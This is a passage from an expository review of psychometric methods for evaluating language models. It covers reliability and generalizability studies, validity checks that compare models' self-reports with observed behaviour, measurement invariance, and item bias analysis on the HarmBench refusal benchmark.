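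A small crossed pilot should come first, because the main source of error differs between tests. Messing recommends averaging over several judges where a test uses them, then adding items or prompts, and doing few reruns. If a published interval reflects only reruns, readers should treat it as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Collecting more data with one judge and one prompt can make the error from relying on them harder to notice, because the interval narrows around that judge's result. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons.

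These results concern the level of a score more than the ranking of models. A judge who is equally strict with every model shifts all their safety rates but not their order, so the 43.8% would drop out of a relative coefficient. A judge who favours particular models would disturb the ranking, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not capture this interaction. Someone choosing the safest of the four models would have to estimate the interaction separately.

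### Preferences and values

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is a full generalizability study of preferences. It tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Five instruments, each run five times, measured how acceptable each outcome was to a model. Two used choices between options, two raised the penalty for collecting points until the model stopped, and one measured how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. Only five models had usable scores throughout. Claude was among those left out, partly because it refused 18.4% of the scored requests.

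The object of measurement here is how a model's profile over the 15 outcomes differs from the other models' profiles. The coefficient was 0.348 with five instruments and five runs, and 0.051 with one of each. Doubling the runs would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Calculated from Hung's components, the coefficient for five instruments would be 0.42 with an unlimited number of runs. A coefficient of 0.8 would take about 38 instruments.

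Hung describes 0.348 as the reliability of the ranking that a model gives the outcomes, but the formula leaves out the part of the ranking that all the models share. A reader who wants to know whether one model really prefers free time to shutdown needs that part too. The shared preferences then count as signal, and an instrument that makes an outcome look worse to every model counts as error. Recalculating from the published components gives

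(0.188 + 0.028) / (0.188 + 0.028 + 0.312/5 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.65

A single run of one instrument gives 0.21. So one model's ranking is more reliable than 0.348 suggests, but still weak when it is based on one instrument.

Some of the five instruments are also nearly duplicates. The forced choice and the model's prediction of its own choice gave profiles that correlated at 0.99, while the forced choice correlated at −0.29 with one of the cost-raising tasks. The estimate of 38 instruments is therefore based on perhaps three or four distinct instruments and deserves about as much caution as the estimate of 48 benchmarks.

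In their study of cultural values, Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in 12 models' answers to ten survey questions with the differences between the models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across reruns to the standard deviation across prompts, then divided by the spread of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. It describes the noise when one question is asked once. Averaging over 30 prompts shrinks random differences between wordings by a factor of about 5.5, so a ratio above 1 does not rule out a reliable average.

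### Wording is one facet among several

Researchers found early on that personality scores depend on the prompt. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), three equivalent ways of asking the same questions gave significantly different results for the same model. A prompt has several parts, so a study that paraphrases only the statements may miss the parts that affect scores most.

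In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models five personas and wrote five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1–5 or A–E). Combining these versions gave 625 prompts for each persona and item. On a Big Five questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of about half a point to one point on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item. For many items, the four kinds of prompt variation together explained more of the variation in answers than the differences between personas did. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the personas may have contained little information about the Big Five, so personas could explain a larger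 share of the variation with larger models and fuller descriptions.

A decision study should give each of these parts its own term. Even with all 625 prompts, the term for the interaction between model and instruction is divided only by five, because there are only five instructions. Twenty-five prompts, each with its own instruction, would divide it by 25 and need far fewer calls.

Question format is another facet. Gringras found that making multiple-choice sycophancy items open-ended raised the rate of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 percentage points and changed the leading model from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. The two formats needed different scoring methods, which may explain some of the change. The coefficient of 0.251 does not include this source of error, because the main study presented each benchmark in only one format.

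### Three common mistakes

Researchers sometimes count runs as respondents. Running five models 20 times each produces 100 rows of data, but only four degrees of freedom for differences between models. If two runs of the same model correlate at 0.97, the formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 100/(1 + 19 × 0.97), or about five. Treating the rows as 100 independent respondents therefore produces intervals that are far too narrow. Runs belong in the design as a facet nested within each combination of model, prompt and item.

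Another mistake is to treat a fixed facet as random. A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study stand for many others the researcher could have used, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and raters as random but the two types of task as fixed. In the caution example, a company might use only the five tested prompts. The interaction between model and prompt is then part of what the company wants to know, and the relative coefficient becomes (0.10 + 0.06/5)/(0.10 + 0.06/5 + 0.007) = 0.94. Treating the prompts as random gives 0.84, which is too low for that company but right for one whose customers will write their own prompts. It also makes no sense for a decision study to assume more conditions than exist. For example, a five-point scale can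 run only upwards or downwards, so nobody can reduce the error by testing ten directions.

The third mistake is to overlook negative variance estimates. Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative value, even though the variance itself cannot be negative. If the mean square for models in the caution example were 2.50 instead of 17.85, the estimate of σ²(m) would be −0.002. Researchers usually report such an estimate as zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative values while calculating the other components and replaces them only at the end, so that replacing them does not distort the other estimates.

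A reported zero can still mislead readers, because it often means that the study was too small to detect a difference. Hung obtained negative estimates for four of the 15 outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, and explains that the design could not separate differences between the models from noise. Failing to detect differences among five models is much weaker than evidence that they agree. *Knowledge without Wisdom*, a 2026 paper, instead calculates its coefficients from a probability distribution over the components, which gives an interval that shows the uncertainty a single zero would hide.

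A negative variance estimate can also mean that the equation omits a source of variance. When models rate items under one prompt, the estimate of σ²(m) equals the average covariance between items, so alpha is negative exactly when that estimate is negative. Response bias caused the alpha of −0.52 that Meyer and colleagues found on a balanced task, so collecting more data would not have fixed it. Adding keying to the design as a fixed facet would capture that bias in a separate component, the interaction between model and keying.

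## Testing scores against behaviour

A model's caution score can be consistent across prompts, items and runs even if it is unrelated to how cautiously the model acts. The questionnaire might reliably measure how the model has learned to describe itself. To find out, researchers have to compare the scores with something outside the test, ideally what the models do when users ask them for help.

### Three kinds of validity evidence

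*Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same trait. Models that score high on one caution test should score high on another. *Discriminant validity* is the lack of such agreement between measures of different traits. If a caution score tracks verbosity as well as it tracks caution, it doesn't measure caution specifically. *Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts something outside the test that the trait should affect, such as the share of borderline requests a model refuses.

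Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity together by measuring several traits with several methods and putting the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For example, a set of models could rate statements about their own caution and verbosity, while people rate the same two traits from the models' replies to users. The diagonal of the matrix gives the reliability of each measure.

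| | Caution, self-report | Verbosity, self-report | Caution, rated by people | Verbosity, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, self-report | 0.93 | | | |
| Verbosity, self-report | 0.45 | 0.94 | | |
| Caution, rated by people | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.62 | |
| Verbosity, rated by people | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The two measures of verbosity correlate at 0.50, more strongly than either does with any measure of caution, as expected if the questionnaire is valid. The two measures of caution correlate at only 0.10, while self-reported caution correlates at 0.45 with self-reported verbosity. For caution, sharing a method apparently matters more than sharing a trait. A response bias could produce this result.

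Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence that they capture the same trait when their methods are very different. Two questionnaires with the same rating scale may agree only because of the scale.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Human ratings of behaviour are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying traits match perfectly. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them, so

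observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. Dividing by the square root gives the *correction for attenuation*, which Spearman published in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

Suppose self-reported verbosity correlates at 0.40 with human ratings that have a reliability of 0.31. If the self-report is almost perfectly reliable, the corrected value is 0.40/√0.31 = 0.40/0.557, or about 0.72. Even a perfect questionnaire could not correlate above 0.56 with ratings this noisy. (These figures come from the study by Contreras, who gets 0.71 from unrounded values.)

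The corrected value estimates how closely the true scores are related. Anyone who uses the questionnaire to predict the ratings is still limited by the observed correlation of 0.40. The correction depends on what counts as error. Contreras estimated the questionnaire's reliability from the stability of self-reports across reruns, which is close to 1. If its reliability across prompt wordings were 0.57, as in the earlier caution example, the corrected value would be 0.40/√(0.57 × 0.31), or about 0.95.

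The correction increases the sampling error in the same proportion as the correlation. The 95% interval for the observed 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.557 gives −0.32 to 1.26. No correlation can exceed 1, and this range still leaves out the uncertainty in the reliability of 0.31. The corrected correlation of 0.72 is therefore little more than a reason to look at verbosity again.

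### Validity across personas

Serapio-García and colleagues looked for all three kinds of evidence in 18 models. The models are now well out of date, but the study's design is still influential.

The researchers used each model to simulate many respondents. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, for example about liking to remodel homes, with five versions of the instructions and five of the response scale, which made 1,250 prompts. Each model answered 419 items under every prompt. These included the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory, so each prompt gave two scores for each trait.

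The convergent correlation in the table is the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. The gap is how far it exceeds the average correlation between different traits, ignoring signs. The researchers required a gap of at least 0.40.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Convergent correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
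| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yes | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. PaLM 62B, which was not instruction-tuned, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, while the reliabilities of its instruction-tuned counterpart averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better. Only five of the 18 models reached the required gap. Even Flan-PaLM 540B, with a gap of 0.51, had an average correlation of about 0.39 between different traits.

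The models also took 11 other tests, of attributes that correlate with the Big Five in people, as a check of criterion validity. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced the human pattern. Their extraversion scores rose with their scores for positive mood, and their agreeableness scores fell as their aggression scores rose. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with scores for valuing achievement and at 0.73 with scores for valuing conformity.

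All of these criteria are questionnaires too. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that the shared method might explain the agreement, so they also compared scores with text the models wrote. Their prompts set a trait to one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely".

In 11 of the 12 models tested, the questionnaire scores closely followed the levels requested in these prompts, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness moved from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt targeted that trait alone, and from 2.88 to 3.52 when it targeted all five.

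The largest model from each of four families then wrote social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts, and a program that estimates personality from text rated the updates. When Flan-PaLM 540B was told to be extremely neurotic, it often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "stressed". At the other extreme, it often used "happy" and "relaxing". Across the four models, questionnaire scores correlated with the text ratings at an average of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire accurately captures personality levels that appear in a model's later behaviour.

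### Why shaping a trait is not measuring a default

The correlation of 0.67 measures how closely two kinds of output from one model change together when the prompt changes. The model's default level of neuroticism does not affect the correlation, because it is the same throughout.

Suppose two models each take a neuroticism questionnaire and write some text, which a program rates on the same scale from 1 to 5:

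| Model | Measure | Instructed to be calm | No instruction | Instructed to be anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Questionnaire | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| A | Text | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| B | Questionnaire | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| B | Text | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |

With instructions, both models' questionnaire scores agree almost perfectly with the text they write. Without instructions, model B scores higher on the questionnaire, but model A writes more anxious text. A researcher who tests only the instructed conditions will conclude that the questionnaire is valid and then use it to rank the models' default behaviour in the wrong order.

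The two outputs agree because the same instruction drives both. Models may also know the questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* that models had memorised items from well-known inventories, including a 40-item questionnaire on values, and could adjust their answers to reach a specified score. This ability shows that a model knows how the test works, but not how it behaves when it has no target score.

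Shaping experiments are still useful to someone who deploys a model with a persona. A company that wants a cheerful tutor, for example, could use a questionnaire to check quickly whether the persona prompt worked.

### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as a single respondent without a persona. The published version, which appeared in March 2026, covers 17 models. The researchers paired three human questionnaires with tasks in which the same attitude might affect what a user receives:

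| Construct | Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Differences in the use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a large US city | Whether white users get wealthier areas |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on realistic dilemmas | Whether the advice upholds a value such as care or authority, as judged by GPT-4o |

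Reliability was moderate. Jung and colleagues measured it as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change to the test. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 human participants. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least 75% of answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism questionnaire stayed the same, and 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's on the racism questionnaire.

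The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (the belief that women need men's protection) at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence of convergent validity. The evidence is weak because, with 17 models, none of the three correlations would differ significantly from zero on the usual two-sided test, and because the questionnaires share a method, which may account for some of the correlation.

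The scores agreed less well with behaviour. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative for sexism and racism, ranging from weak to strong, and at best weakly positive for the moral values. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

Unreliable questionnaires could explain correlations near zero, but they less easily explain a strong negative one, because random error pulls a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If developers train some models more heavily to reject such statements, those models will get low scores whatever their letters are like.

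Model size may also contribute to the negative correlation. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire while giving more unequal housing recommendations. A larger model might be better at recognising a prejudiced statement and also make more use of what users say about themselves, including their race. Size would then produce a negative correlation even if questionnaire scores were unrelated to behaviour among models of equal size. Sixteen models are too few to separate these explanations.

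The tasks are also flawed measures. Jung and colleagues used only one per construct, and although a letter that calls a woman warm may harm her chances of getting a job, it covers only a small part of what sexism could mean in a language model. Their results give good reason not to use a low questionnaire score as evidence that a model treats people equally, but less reason to think that a high score is a good sign.

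### Items about what models do

Human questionnaires may fail because their traits do not fit language models. Contreras tested this explanation with 300 items written for language models. Of these, 240 were statements to rate, such as one about giving more background than the user asked for, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations.

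The rated statements produced five factors, listed in the table below, which retained 100 of the 240 items. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor. When Contreras compared two separate halves of the runs, the similarity between their factor loadings was at least 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that the factors recur across runs. The factors also mostly replicated when any one developer's models were removed, although the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

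Contreras sampled behaviour by writing 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, and collecting five replies to each from every model, for a total of 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for all five traits. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set, except that no judge rated models from its own developer.

| Factor | What high scorers claim to do | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
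|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to users and engage with them | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Stay within the request and withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Give original and opinionated answers | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
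| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports bore little relation to either set of ratings. The mean correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

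Verbosity is the partial exception. People's ratings of the models' verbosity correlated with the models' self-reports at 0.40, though the interval includes zero. When Contreras compared the models separately on each of the 20 requests, the correlation averaged 0.22 (p = 0.008) and was positive for 13 of them. But self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12), and only somewhat better predicted how often a model offered further help (0.35). Models that rate themselves as verbose may therefore add more unrequested material without writing longer replies.

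The study's limits affect some factors more than others. People's ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so the highest correlation even a perfect self-report could have reached was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor. The intervals are also wide, because the study covered only 25 models. For responsiveness the upper end is 0.46, or about 0.67 after correcting for the unreliable ratings, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible, as it does for boldness. For guardedness the upper end is 0.16, or about 0.2 after correction. Guardedness therefore gives the best evidence of a real gap between self-report and behaviour, at least as this set of requests measured it.

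Contreras also compared the questionnaire's rated statements with its scenarios. Both covered the same habits and should have ranked the models similarly, but their average correlation was −0.07. The self-reports therefore failed a test of convergent validity even before they were compared with behaviour.

### When AI judges agree with self-reports

The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale works fairly well.

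If a single trait explained the correlations among all three measures, with loadings of a for self-report, b for the judges and c for people, then self-report and people would correlate at ac. The product of the other two correlations, ab × bc = ab²c, cannot exceed ac because b is at most 1, so ac should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is 0.18, so the judges and the self-reports seem to share something that people's ratings lack. It might be an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, acquired in training. Length and formatting do not explain it, since controlling for them left the correlation between self-report and judges intact.

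The evidence is suggestive at best. With 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance. Self-reports tracked the judges significantly more closely than they tracked people (p = 0.04), but that result would not survive a correction for testing five factors. An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim and reported a positive correlation for guardedness. Contreras later found that the analysis had not reversed the scores of items that count against a factor. Fixing this error weakened the claim and removed the guardedness result.

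AI judges have at least one clear bias in these data. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges came close to measuring only length. Averaging the ratings of several judges does not remove a bias they all share.

### Too little behaviour, or the wrong method?

A defender of self-report can object that 20 requests are too few to reveal a disposition. Most of them also give a model little chance to show any particular trait. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, may reveal boldness but is unlikely to reveal guardedness. When Contreras counted only the four requests written to test guardedness, the correlation between self-reported and observed guardedness rose from −0.14 to 0.35, and it was positive for each of the four.

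This result is the best support for the objection, but it comes from about six to nine ratings per model, and the interval still includes zero. The same restriction changed the correlation for responsiveness from 0.18 to −0.42, on ratings whose estimated reliability was slightly below zero. The average correlation across all five factors was 0.01. Self-report still did not predict behaviour in general when the requests were more relevant, though the question remains open for guardedness.

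The reliability estimates may also be too high. Contreras split each model's ratings at random, so two ratings of the same reply could end up in different halves. Peculiarities of that reply then count as stable features of the model. If the ratings would be less reliable with new requests, the true correlations are further from zero than the corrected ones. But correction makes a negative correlation more negative, so it cannot improve the results for a scale such as deference or guardedness.

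A larger study is feasible. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. If scores correlate at 0.8 within families of five, the 244 models are equivalent to about 58 independent ones, which is just enough. Someone would still have to collect and rate a broad sample of behaviour from each model, which is much more work than giving it a questionnaire.

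Another reply is that self-report is the wrong method, but behavioural tests can still reveal traits. The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench supports this, since the two use different requests and scoring programs. No questionnaire discussed here agrees nearly as closely with behaviour. Jung and colleagues also recommend behavioural tests, with tasks that resemble real use and psychological theory guiding which parts of a construct they cover.

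Scoring programs and option labels can distort the results of behavioural tests too, so a behavioural test of caution needs its own multitrait-multimethod matrix, with different tasks and different ways of scoring them. People should rate at least some of the replies, because comparing only AI judges' ratings cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share.

More specific questions might also improve self-report. In Hung's study, models' predictions of their own choices nearly matched the choices they made. The two methods are so similar that this is weak evidence about open-ended behaviour, but a researcher could test that directly by showing a model a request, asking whether it would add a disclaimer, and then sending the same request in a fresh conversation. If the predictions were accurate, the questionnaires probably failed because they asked about habits in general. If not, rewording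 the general statements would be unlikely to help.

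## Testing whether items work alike in different groups

A caution questionnaire might predict refusals well among each of two developers' models, yet give one developer's models higher scores at the same level of caution. This could happen if one item covers a habit that this developer trains for separately. Researchers therefore have to check each item for this bias before comparing the two groups.

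### An intercept and a loading for each item

For rated items, the usual measurement model is a straight line:

xᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here x is the rating that respondent i gives to item j, and θ is the respondent's trait. The *intercept* τ is the expected rating from a respondent with θ = 0. The loading λ is how much the expected rating rises when the trait rises by one unit. It is no longer a correlation, because x keeps its original scale from 1 to 5. The residual ε contains random noise and anything specific to the item.

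Researchers usually test measurement invariance in steps, and each step requires everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The grouping of the items, but no scores |
| Metric | Loadings | Correlations with other variables, and the effects of prompts or training |
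| Scalar | Intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | Residual variances | The spread of scores around a given trait level |

Suppose a prompt raises caution by one unit in each of two groups of models. If an item has a loading of 0.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, its ratings rise by half a point in the first and a quarter of a point in the second, so the prompt looks half as effective in the second group. Equal loadings prevent this mistake, but the groups' average ratings may still differ for reasons unrelated to caution.

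For example, two developers' models might have the same average caution, θ = 0, and rate five items that all have loadings of 0.5. The intercepts are all 3, except that "I mention side effects even when users have not asked about them" has an intercept of 3.5 for the second developer's models because a company policy requires medical warnings. The first developer's models then average 3.0 across the five items and the second's average 3.1, the same gap that a real difference of 0.2 in caution would produce. Someone who used only the side-effects item would infer a difference of 1.

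The researcher can spot the odd item here because the other four agree. If all five intercepts were half a point higher, the ratings would look the same as those of models that are one unit more cautious, and no analysis of them could tell the two explanations apart. Every test of scalar invariance therefore needs *anchor items*, which the researcher assumes work alike in both groups.

Response bias also changes intercepts. If one developer's models tend to choose high numbers, scalar invariance fails for every item. On a balanced test with equal loadings, however, the shifts cancel and the averages remain comparable.

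To run the tests, a program fits the measurement model to both groups at once, then adds one set of constraints at a time and checks how much worse the fit becomes. Researchers commonly reject a step if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) uses this sequence to compare simulated men and women in questionnaire data generated with language models. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural version and 0.953 with equal loadings, but it dropped to 0.932 with equal intercepts. So the average scores of the two groups are not safely comparable, although the correlations within each group are comparable. A researcher could try to make the averages comparable by finding the items responsible and giving them separate intercepts.

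### Comparing one model with another

Scalar invariance guarantees that two respondents with the same trait level have the same expected score. But someone reading a test result knows the score and wants to infer the trait level. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that scalar invariance does not justify this inference for individual sum scores.

Take ten items that have intercepts of 3 and loadings of 0.5 in both groups, so that the expected sum is 30 + 5θ. A model that scores 35 would have θ = 1 if the score contained no error. But high scores tend to owe something to luck or to the peculiarities of the items, so the best estimate lies between 1 and the average trait in the model's group, κ:

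expected θ = ω × (S − 30)/5 + (1 − ω) × κ

S is the sum score, and ω (omega) is the share of the variance in sum scores that comes from the trait. With an omega of 0.8, a score of 35 gives a trait estimate of 0.8 if the developer's models average 0 on the trait, and 1.0 if they average 1. The estimates also differ if two groups both average 0 but have different omegas. A score of 40 then gives 1.8 with an omega of 0.9, and 1.4 with an omega of 0.7. Equal sum scores are therefore fully comparable only if the groups also have equal trait averages and equal omegas.

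The error is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire that people with more and less education answered. Both conditions failed, but two people with the same score, one from each group, differed in expected resilience by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or lower out of 40. A high omega keeps the error small, and adding items raises omega more than rerunning the test does.

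Whether to use a group's average depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting a model's behaviour should probably use it, but a regulator deciding whether one model passes may not want to credit it with the cautious behaviour of other models in its group.

### Matching models before comparing them

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem in a single item, and most methods for detecting it were designed for items that respondents pass or fail. On a refusal test, a model might pass by refusing a harmful request. The *Mantel-Haenszel* test sorts models into bands with similar trait estimates, then compares the groups within each band.

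Suppose a band contains ten models from each of two developers. Eight of the first developer's models pass an item and two fail, so their odds of passing are 8/2 = 4. Five of the second developer's models pass and five fail, so their odds are 5/5 = 1. The odds ratio is 4/1 = 4. If the item worked alike for both developers' models, the ratio should be near 1.

To combine the bands, let A and B be the numbers of the first developer's models that pass and fail, let C and D be the same numbers for the second developer, and let N be the total in the band:

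odds ratio = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

The example band contributes 40/20 = 2 to the top of the ratio and 10/20 = 0.5 to the bottom. If nine of ten models from each developer pass in a higher band, that band adds 0.45 to both, and the combined ratio is 2.45/0.95, or about 2.6. The test can miss DIF that changes direction between bands. For example, if the second developer had the 8-to-5 advantage in the higher band, the combined ratio would be exactly 1.

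A difference in average scores is not DIF, as another invented item shows:

| Trait band | First developer's models that pass | Second developer's models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| High | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 24 of 35 (69%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Within every band, the two developers' models pass at the same rate. The first developer has more models in the high band, which accounts for the entire gap between 69% and 45%. The item correctly reflects that the first developer's models refuse more. Throwing out every item that two groups pass at different rates would remove the evidence of any real difference between them.

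### One HarmBench score and three kinds of item

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of them (Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest) were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, the responses contain little information about how models differ. That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67.

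The analysis covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items, excluding two that could not be used. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had rated each response on a five-point scale, and a model passed an item only if both gave its response the best rating. The items were 199 direct requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The researchers first checked whether one trait could account for the responses. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several measurement models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the observed outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting a 67% chance of passing would score about 0.63.

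| Measurement model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions, 2PL | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three factors, one per item type, 2PL | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, one per harm domain, 2PL | 0.255 |

The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single trait. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a well-fitted 2PL should match the training responses at least as closely. But the published AIC values imply that the one-dimensional 2PL had a log-loss of about 0.47 on those responses, compared with 0.31 for the Rasch model, so the program apparently failed to find a good fit. The fairer comparison, which Stewart and colleagues also make, is between 0.322 for the best one-dimensional version and 0.258 for the three-factor model. The three-factor model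 did better on all five random splits of the data, and using Rasch models throughout gives a similar gap (0.330 against 0.263).

The copyright items account for much of the separation. The factor for direct requests correlated at 0.785 with the factor for requests in context, but at only 0.451 with the copyright factor. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it, which has little to do with recognising a harmful request. Without the copyright items, two factors still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). These results strongly support reporting copyright separately, but give much weaker support to the idea that the other two item types measure different dispositions.

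The researchers then looked for DIF between OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11, using three trait bands. They also ran a logistic regression that predicts each response from the model's trait estimate and developer. To set a lenient and a strict threshold for flagging items, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF. The lenient threshold flags 5% of DIF-free items, or about 20 if none of the 398 items has DIF. The strict threshold flags one or more items in only 5% of the simulated sets.

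| How the researchers matched models | Strict, Mantel-Haenszel | Strict, logistic | Lenient, Mantel-Haenszel | Lenient, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one overall trait | 13 | 17 | 94 | 102 |
| Within the three item types | 1 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Within the seven harm domains | 2 | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Matching models on one overall trait can create DIF when a test mixes several dispositions. For example, two models might each pass 60 of 100 items, but one passes 40 of 50 direct requests and 20 of 50 copyright items, while the other passes 30 of each. The odds ratio between the two models on a typical direct request is then (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.6), or about 2.7, even if no single item favours either model. Comparing models with similar scores on direct requests removes this discrepancy.

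This probably explains most of the strict flags, but some of the 13 may result from poor matching if the researchers took the overall trait estimates from the badly fitted 2PL. About 50 items also still exceed the lenient threshold within item types, well over the 20 or so expected by chance. Matching within a type can hide a real difference. If one developer had trained its models specifically against cybercrime, matching on the cybercrime score would remove most of the effect. All the strict Mantel-Haenszel flags that remained after matching by harm domain were in cybercrime, as were four of the five logistic ones.

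Stewart and colleagues report how many items they flagged in each category, but not which ones or which developer's models did better on them. Readers therefore cannot check whether the flagged requests have anything in common, such as a phrase that one company's safety training covers.

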